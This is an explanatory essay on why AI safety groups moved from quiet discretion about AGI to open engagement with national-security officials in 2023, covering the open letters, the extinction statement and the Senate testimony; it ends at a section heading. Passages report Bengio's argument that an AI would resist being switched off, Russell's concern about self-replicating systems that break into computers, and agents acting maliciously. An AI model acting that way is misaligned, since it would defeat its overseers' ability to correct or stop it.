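# Why AI Safety Organizations Turned to Open National-Security Engagement After ChatGPT

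## What AI safety organizations said to governments before ChatGPT

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, research groups and funders whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. (Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ many people who share this concern, but they are a separate case because they also build and sell the technology.) Until late 2022, most AI safety organizations said little to officials or the public about their greatest worry, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who worked on AI risk were testifying in the US Senate, signing a public warning about extinction and staffing a British government taskforce.

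Definitions of AGI vary. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes a US government committee that described AGI as a machine as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", a stricter standard than matching people on most tasks. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley and one of the oldest groups in the field.) *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with specialists, defined AGI as a machine that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Two people's AGI timelines, or forecasts of when AGI will arrive, may therefore differ only because they define AGI differently.

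The discretion norm was the informal practice of not stressing AGI or extinction risk to officials and the public, though people broke it. One participant has since described a conscious effort over many years, by MIRI and others, to keep the subject from becoming a major political issue. Yet MIRI had written to the White House about AGI in 2016.

### Dealings with government before 2023

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI and then asked the public for comments. MIRI replied, as did the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds and promotes work on large-scale risks. All three discussed AI safety openly. Andrew Critch of MIRI used the term AGI and urged that the scientists who would one day build it learn to look for failures as security testers do. The Oxford group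 listed research problems, including how to stop an AI from resisting human interruption. The Future of Life Institute called for more research funding.

In its main submission, MIRI raised the problem of race dynamics, arguing that engineers who fear losing a race have more reason to cut corners on safety. But its requests were mild. It wanted government to encourage technical research and, in the long run, to give AI designers incentives to cooperate, and it recommended against broad regulation.

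The administration answered that October. The committee wrote that general AI was at least decades off and that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy", because the sensible near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. President Obama said in an interview that he had directed his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. MIRI called the recommendations on AGI reasonable. The two sides were fairly close, since both wanted research now and would leave policy for later. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, was more dismissive. In 2017 it told the department that most computer scientists considered talk of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best.

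The largest commitment before ChatGPT was to a new think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). On 28 February 2019, Muehlhauser (2019) announced in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* that Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work and now called Coefficient Giving, was backing the center. The first grant was $55 million over five years, which made CSET the largest US center on AI policy, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total above $100 million.

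CSET's founders had backgrounds in national security. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created the year before. He had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. His colleagues included a former senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former Pentagon director of cyber policy plans. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national security policymakers were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. The plan, then, was to give better advice directly to the people most likely to start a race.

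The same page lists the risk that CSET, by drawing attention to the overlap of security and AI, might bring on regulation too early and do harm. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Its account of the grant discusses the risks of "advanced AI" for several pages but never mentions AGI. Helen Toner, who left Open Philanthropy to become CSET's director of strategy, was similarly cautious in public. The topics listed for her 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Helen Toner on security and emerging technology*, include why talk of an AI "arms race" was premature.

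Others prepared to have influence later. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, advised readers to build credibility over many years of service so that they would be well placed during an "AI crunch time", a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years when the most important decisions would be made. He guessed it would begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came this century, and he put technology and national security policymakers in the US and China first among those who would decide. Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship to place people in US technology policy. Matheny took senior posts in the Biden White House and then became president of RAND, the research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Contact with the security establishment was therefore well under way by 2022, but most of these people avoided the topic of AGI.

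### Why they kept quiet about AGI

The most fully developed argument against alerting governments to AGI was that it could set off a race between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the harm that can follow from drawing powerful actors' attention to a technology's strategic value, even when nobody reveals a technical secret. Explaining the danger of AGI also means explaining its power, and a defense ministry may act only on the power. It might then start a program, prompting rivals to start their own and leaving everyone with less time and more reason to skimp on safety. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) made this argument on 19 December 2022 and added that governments have a worrying record of not caring whether a powerful technology is dangerous.

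Siméon Campos, who wrote the advice, was not very sure of it. He gave 60 percent odds to a narrower claim, that avoiding publicity makes more sense if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes later, when governments would probably have noticed anyway. He also said the advice held only while governments knew little about AGI. If they were already discussing it, he thought talking about accidents was likely a good strategy.

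*Are you really in a race?*, an essay about the physicist Leo Szilárd and the nuclear analyst Daniel Ellsberg, makes a historical case for the fear. It argues that the United States would not have sprinted for the atomic bomb unless many scientists had pressed for it and volunteered, and that their efforts may have brought the weapon forward by a decade. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, caught up four years after the war. The example shows that well-meaning experts can start a sprint, but it is little evidence of how often they do, because it relies on a guess about what would otherwise have happened in one wartime program.

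Many people were also afraid of looking absurd. Akash Wasil, who met with congressional staff in 2023, recalled that before GPT-4 many in the field expected to "look weird/crazy" if they raised extinction with policymakers, though he was unsure how accurate that expectation had been. The 2016 comments to the White House give it some support. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", and the main association of AI researchers wrote that most of its field was skeptical of superintelligence. Hillary Clinton recalled in her memoir of the 2016 campaign that her staff dreaded her bringing up robots at a town hall in Iowa. But the officials who answered MIRI in 2016 discussed extinction soberly, if only for a few paragraphs. Outside groups that wrote to the government seem to have risked no more than polite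 dismissal. A junior official with a career to protect may have risked more, but there is little evidence either way.

Even if a minister had listened, it isn't clear what the organizations would have asked for. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, closed a long series of essays on AI with *Call to vigilance* (Karnofsky, 2021) instead of the usual call to action, because it was an open question which actions would help and which would harm. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, reported that after hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field he found very little consensus on which policy goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities was still trying to find out which goals to pursue. *Survey on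 intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes how it sent 229 people a questionnaire about 53 possible goals and got 107 replies. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, around the time officials began to ask the field what it wanted.

Finally, many people doubted that governments could help at all. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) was "honestly nervous" about most ways that governments might get involved. He wrote that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and that they lean toward what he called the competition frame (we must build powerful AI before other countries do) over the caution frame (AI could endanger everyone at once, so countries should cooperate). His few suggestions included hiring officials who understood the risks and gathering intelligence on AI capabilities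 abroad, partly so that nobody would race out of paranoia. Karnofsky published this on 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's release, so some reluctance to involve governments persisted after it.

Three of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* expressed the doubt more bluntly, saying that the field had long underrated public opinion and policy. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, attributed this to a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, the online community in which much of the field grew up. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

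Most testimony about the norm came afterwards, when ChatGPT had made outreach look like the obvious course, and many of the people who gave it had a reason to criticize or defend the old habit. Wasil was arguing for more contact with policymakers when he described the fear of looking crazy, Elmore wanted a mass movement, and those who had stayed quiet had their own judgment to defend. The interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024 and include nobody from MIRI, although several interviewees criticized it. Documents from before the change are better evidence and support all four reasons, but they show people weighing their own choices rather than describing a shared rule. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) comes closest to describing such a rule as it operated. Katja Grace, a researcher who runs expert surveys on AI, agreed that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on slowing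 AI down, which is a related but different subject, and the objections she had heard included lost arms races and ignorant regulators. She also warned that she saw only part of a large community.

Some of the silence may also have been due to a shortage of people. A former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute recalled that dozens of projects, including better public communication about extinction risk, each deserved a whole organization, but nobody was free to take them on.

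### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. Officials and the public immediately began paying more attention to AI. Legislators had previously relied on others to tell them what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could do, but now anyone with a browser could try it. The large technology companies were also visibly hurrying to catch up.

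This weakened the race argument most. An attention hazard requires an audience that is not yet paying attention, and Campos's condition stopped holding within months of his stating it. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots*, a forum post from the spring of 2023, gives a first-person account of the change. It describes having been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, for fear that they would invest and bring it closer. After ChatGPT and the race it started, talking to them seemed one of the best options left. Rethink Priorities changed course more quietly. It had made readers request access to its survey results. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because so many people had requested access that the folder had reached its sharing limit.

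The fear of ridicule also eased, since AI was in the news every day. But ChatGPT's release did not settle what the organizations should ask for, and it gave nobody a new reason to trust governments. Two of the field's four old doubts were therefore still unresolved when it gained a policy window, a limited period in which officials are unusually open to new ideas on an issue. Ben Cottier, another interviewee in *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought the field should have been better prepared for its worries to go mainstream.

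| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause |
| 24 April 2023 | British government announces the taskforce that became the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
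| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 25 July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testify before the same subcommittee |
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce names its advisory board |
| 13 September 2023 | Senate holds its first AI Insight Forum |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
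| 6 December 2023 | Senate holds its last AI Insight Forums |

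## The 2023 open letters and the extinction statement

Between March and May 2023, people worried about AI made three well-publicized appeals that differed mainly in how much they asked for. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite worldwide halt, even at some risk of war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that asked for no particular policy. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, and it got the warmest official reception of the three.

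### The pause letter and the TIME article

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, and reached the newspapers a week later. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. Its longer list of requests for policymakers included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would be narrow, allowing other AI research and the use of products already on the market to continue.

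The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". It never used the word extinction or mentioned national security.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, an AI company. The institute's count later passed 31,000. But few people at the leading AI labs signed the letter, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. This is unsurprising, since the letter asked their employers to stop work on their next big product.

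Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger. On 29 March he published an article in TIME calling for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, a phrase quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

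Both appeals came up at the White House on 30 March, when a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter urged. She said its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already dealt with several of the challenges, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The reporter then read out Yudkowsky's line about everyone dying and asked if she agreed that it did not sound good. There was laughter several times during the exchange, and Jean-Pierre ended by thanking the reporter for the drama (White House, 2023). The following Tuesday, another reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023).

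The administration responded politely to the letter with a document largely about civil rights. Warnings of extinction were still close to the edge of what people could say in politics without being dismissed.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May, to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

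David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, came up with the idea of using one sentence, which he thought would draw wider agreement than another long letter. Akash Wasil, who was working on policy at CAIS, helped draft the statement before he left for Washington in May. In a later dialogue, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath), he recalled being gloomy about it and wondering what another open letter could do. The statement was one of about 20 projects on a list. In hindsight, he considered it more than a hundred times as important as many other things he had done, though he was judging his own work.

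CAIS first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The sentence then reached the major labs, where some employees signed it.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that the center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. It hoped to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger or what to do about it. The center probably had no alternative, because the field still had no agreed list of policies and each added demand would have driven away some signatories. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and had just called for a pause, could sign the one-sentence statement, and so could Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, the company that had built GPT-4.

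More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several professors from Chinese universities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, had also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signatory by email or personal contact, and Meta's leaders had not signed. Some signatories came from arms control and defense, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and, according to The Herald, Des Browne, a former British defense secretary.

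The list is good evidence that the signatories were willing to say this in public, but poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign or never heard of it. Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected scientists who had signed but that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction, and he cited the computer scientist Chris Manning on the field's "large, quiet majority". Readers also can't tell from the sentence how likely or how near each signatory thought the danger was. DW observed in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the statement left out what the risks were, how to reduce them and who should be responsible.

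### How a joint signature creates common knowledge

In a short preamble, CAIS wrote that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement should make it easier. CAIS also hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Strictly, a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

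In a hypothetical group of a hundred researchers, 80 privately think that AI might cause human extinction. Each of the 80 would say so publicly if she expected at least 20 colleagues to do the same, since nobody could then dismiss her as a crank. But she hears almost nobody say it, so she assumes most of them disagree, guesses that perhaps five people share her view, and keeps quiet. Her colleagues then take her silence for disagreement too. All 80 may stay quiet for years, although each would speak if she knew how many shared her view.

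Suppose someone tells each researcher in confidence that 80 of the hundred are worried. She then knows that her colleagues are worried, but not whether they have heard the number too, so she still can't predict whether they would speak up. A published list of names removes that doubt too, because everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it. The organizers also collect the names before releasing them together, so nobody has to go first. Anyone who speaks afterwards takes less of a risk because they can point to the list, and each new speaker makes it a little easier for the next.

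Hendrycks described the situation similarly in 2023, telling Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when in fact many expressed concern privately. The statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Wasil began citing it in meetings with congressional staff as soon as it was out. A speaker in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* went further and took the statement to show that the risk itself was now common knowledge. But the list of signatories could only make it common knowledge that these people were worried, which did not establish whether they were right to worry.

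This account fits the most famous signatories poorly, because they had already spoken publicly. Bengio had signed the pause letter, Hinton had been giving interviews since he left Google, and Altman had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong". The joint statement probably mattered more for lab employees and less prominent academics, who had more to lose by speaking alone. It may also have mattered for officials, who could now raise extinction by quoting somebody else. The evidence that signatories were waiting for others to join them is mostly Hendrycks's word, since no one seems to have asked them beforehand why they were keeping quiet.

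### Marketing, or a decoy from present harms

Many critics doubted the executives' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. On this view, warning that a product could end the world flatters its maker because it implies that the product is very powerful. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the warnings to shouting "hold me back!" and called them a form of bluffing, although he allowed that most signatories meant well. On the day the statement was released, Goudarzi (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

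Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it. In their view, the industry leaders who had signed the extinction statement were the people best placed to gain power from AI, and the regulations those leaders were calling for would strengthen their position further.

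Marketing doesn't explain why Hinton, who had given up his job, signed the statement, or why professors of climate science and public health did. It is a more plausible motive for the executives, and hard to rule out because the CAIS sentence committed nobody to anything. The pause letter would have required a sacrifice from the labs, and few of their people signed it. DW also noted that Altman, while calling for regulation, had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, before partly retracting the threat. Yet an executive who sincerely feared extinction and also wanted to win the race might have behaved the same way, so the signatures can't settle whether the executives were sincere.

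The other complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Elizabeth Renieris, a researcher at Oxford, said in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* that she worried more about biased automated decisions and the spread of misinformation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also named mass surveillance and military misuse as neglected problems.

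Lazar and colleagues turned the complaint into a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once. If they believed, as most probably did, that the danger was some way off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, then more urgent risks should come first. The dilemma leaves out dangers that are years away but take years to prepare for. Hendrycks seems to have had this in mind when he said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

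He answered the complaint directly, saying that societies can manage several risks at once. He told Popular Science that it would be equally reckless to focus only on present harms or to ignore them, and he told the BBC that work on today's problems could help with later ones. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people could discuss both present and future risks.

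Hendrycks was surely right that a society can deal with more than one danger, but his critics' claim was about what happens in practice, when ministers and editors have limited time. Researchers later tested that claim by experiment.

Some critics thought the fear was unfounded. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that most AI researchers reacted to prophecies of doom by "face palming". Arvind Narayanan had said that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to pose such a risk. Narayanan's claim has held up less well than official assessments might suggest. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but that AI agents had by then acted autonomously and maliciously in ways people did not fully understand.

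### Why the comparison invited a security response

The framing of a problem can matter as much as the facts, because people tend to look for remedies that suit the kind of problem they think they have. If CAIS had compared AI to medicines or cars, the obvious response would have been a product regulator. Nuclear war and, to a lesser extent, pandemics are the business of defense ministries, intelligence agencies and national security staff, whose job includes planning for disasters that may never happen. Both threats also cross borders, so summits and treaties are a natural response.

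CAIS encouraged the comparison. Its press release headline described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks called for as much effort as countries had devoted to preventing one. The BBC's list of possible disasters, taken from the center's website, began with weapons and gave the example of drug-discovery tools being used to make chemical weapons. A week before the statement, OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

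The comparison also risked creating an attention hazard, because it put AI on a par with nuclear weapons in power as well as danger. Hendrycks likened his position to that of nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The example was unfortunate because Szilárd, one of those scientists, later pressed for the bomb. In its favor, the CAIS sentence described a danger to everyone and mentioned no rival country, and Chinese scientists had signed it.

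The day after its release, a reporter at the White House asked whether the National Security Council took the warning seriously. John Kirby, the council's spokesman, answered that there was "promise" and "peril" in AI and that "we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). This exchange does not show that the statement changed the administration's mind. Jean-Pierre had already said in March, amid the laughter, that the administration was taking AI "very seriously". Kirby was there to answer foreign policy questions, and the reporter chose to ask about his council. Biden and Vice President Harris had also met the heads of several AI companies by then. Still, the answer in May drew no laughter and came from a national security official, whereas in March the press secretary had pointed to a document about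 civil rights.

On 1 June Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that some scientists were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". Musto (2023), in *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*, quotes him attributing this to a meeting with eight scientists in the Oval Office, so it is unclear whether the extinction statement influenced his remark.

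Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded more directly. He shared the statement on Twitter, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters that he wanted people to be reassured. Within a week, his adviser Matt Clifford warned that AI could help produce deadly weapons within two years (The Irish Times, *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023). Lazar and colleagues, who were among the critics, had similarly argued that a malicious person using AI would become dangerous long before AI did on its own. A security ministry can act on that concern without taking a view on extinction.

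Sunak returned to the CAIS statement on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, and quoted it in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He discussed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime before losing control of AI, which he called an extreme and unlikely case. He told people not to lose sleep over it and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning of such risks. He did not rush to regulate, but announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, arguing that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

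Sunak's speech is the clearest case of a politician using the statement as CAIS had hoped, since he could talk about extinction while attributing the claim to experts. But the speech doesn't show that the statement changed British policy. His government had announced its AI taskforce five weeks before the statement came out, and he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei the week before it. People in the field still disagree about whether the open letters changed opinion at all or whether ChatGPT had already done so.

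## Testimony, forums and security briefings in Washington

The best-known AI hearing of 2023 took place on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a critic of current AI. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the subcommittee could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". None of the witnesses came from an AI safety organization, although the Future of Life Institute sent a memorandum for the record.

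### How Altman answered the question about superhuman AI

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, read aloud a line Altman wrote in 2015 that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

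According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman replied that he expected a significant impact on jobs that was hard to predict, and that he thought the jobs of the future would be better. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". He did not correct the senator's reading of his sentence. Marcus did so a few minutes later, saying that he doubted employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He also said the technology could go "quite wrong". He didn't mention extinction or describe how the harm would come about.

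Altman mostly talked to senators about employment, perhaps because that was the easiest part of the question to answer. But he signed the extinction statement that same month, so he was evidently willing to use the word "extinction" in public. He also suggested licensing AI models above some threshold of capability and creating an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. These proposals make more sense if he had a large danger in mind.

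Only Marcus mentioned AGI by name in that exchange. He thought it might be 50 years away and would then replace a large share of human jobs.

### What the July witnesses forecast

When the subcommittee met again on 25 July, Blumenthal's opening was very different. He said the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" held people's attention, and he described human extinction as a risk that experts took seriously. He added that the written testimony had reinforced those fears. The three witnesses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had all signed the extinction statement. Russell was the only one who ran an AI safety organization, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

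Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI risks by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation had already arrived, large-scale misuse, above all in biology, would follow in two to three years, and threats to humanity from autonomous systems would come at some later, unspecified date. He asked the senators to concentrate on misuse, and was unusually frank about why someone worried about extinction would lead with national security. The long-term risks might sound like science fiction, he wrote, and were so abstract and distant that it might be best to approach them indirectly, through nearer dangers that would "serve as practice".

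The biological forecast came out of six months of testing by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, who examined whether AI systems could supply the steps in making a weapon that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of mid-2023 supplied some of these steps, but unreliably and with gaps. Amodei extrapolated from there, writing that the number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

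That range is too wide to show how much a model would need to grow before it could fill in the missing steps. For obvious reasons, Amodei published only coarse results and offered senators the details in private, so outsiders could not check the most important part of the argument. Still, the forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make such a weapon. That is a weaker claim than saying the model could supply every step.

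Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, forecast human-level AI, meaning AI comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks, within a few years to a couple of decades. He had previously expected it to take a few decades to a century. The possibility of it arriving within five years worried him most, because he thought scientists and regulators would need longer to prepare. On his website, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gave a more exact range of 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. The following week, he wrote to a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. In that statement, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he gave a separate forecast for misuse, which he expected to directly threaten democracy and national security within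 one to three years.

Russell used the strictest definition of AGI, machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension", and declined to predict when it would arrive. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) argued that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves, and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, including a way for systems to plan over long periods. He did report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would not be surprised by something like AGI within a decade, and that Geoffrey Hinton expected it in 5 to 20 years.

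Russell's case for acting didn't depend on any of these dates. He recounted how, in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilárd read about it in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that preparing too early was far better than preparing too late. He also wrote that there was now a "window of opportunity" to assert control over AI "while the issue holds our collective attention". A leading researcher was thus giving Congress the policy-window reason at the time, rather than in hindsight.

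The witnesses' forecasts of AGI were much vaguer than their forecasts of particular dangers:

| Witness | AGI or human-level AI | Particular dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus (May) | Perhaps 50 years | No date |
| Amodei (July) | No date | Help with every step of a biological attack in 2–3 years; truly autonomous models somewhat later |
| Bengio (July and August) | A few years to a couple of decades | Misuse threatening democracy and security in 1–3 years; loss of control possible in a few years |
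| Russell (July) | No date of his own | No date, but chatbots were already giving dangerous advice |

In the July transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of them had said that. Bengio answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, since nobody can predict research. Amodei repeated his forecast of two to three years for biological misuse and said truly autonomous models would take more time, though perhaps "not a whole lot more". Neither told the chairman directly that he had misunderstood. A listener could easily have concluded that Anthropic expected AGI by 2026, when Amodei had forecast only biological misuse on that timeline.

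### Biological weapons, loss of control and China

Russell's evidence on biology was about systems that people could already use. In one experiment, students at MIT spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. In another case, researchers had a drug-discovery model propose molecules, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 that they predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Making a weapon takes much more than proposing a molecule, and the students did not try to make anything. Bengio feared that going from a design to a weapon would become easier once an AI could order DNA online and hire people who didn't know what they were helping to build.

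Bengio also explained to the senators how someone might lose control of an AI without anyone intending harm. If a person gives the system a goal that it can't reach once it is switched off, staying on becomes a goal too, and this conflicts with the person's attempt to switch it off. He argued that patching the original instructions would not reliably help, because nobody can foresee every loophole, and with a powerful enough system the first failure might be irreparable.

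Russell made a related argument about King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He thought language models posed a worse problem, because they learn by imitating people and may pick up human goals that nobody chose or can inspect. He wanted to require a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and to remove any system that did so from the market. Bengio estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he described no calculation behind the figure. To address the remaining risk, he proposed that several democracies jointly run secure laboratories to develop defenses, some of them classified.

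The new Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended senators and witnesses for a substantive discussion of existential risk. The discussion was more substantive than in May, but the hearing is also relevant to the old fear that explaining AI's power would encourage a race.

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the supply chain for AI chips so that the United States could "maintain its lead". He also wrote that giving up the technology would hand its power to adversaries. Hawley took up the supply chain at once, asking where companies made their chips, what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI, and whether Congress should restrict Chinese components. He ended by calling for decoupling from China. Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, thought people had slightly overstated the threat, since Chinese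 developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. Bengio wanted to agree on safety rules with China.

Hawley was already worried about China, so the exchange is weak evidence that the three AI researchers' testimony caused anything. It does show how readily a discussion of shared dangers became one about rivalry, and that one of the witnesses had supplied the opening. Amodei thought a secure American lead would give the country "breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly. Blumenthal likened the industry to a gold rush and did not think a pause would happen.

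### The briefings for all senators

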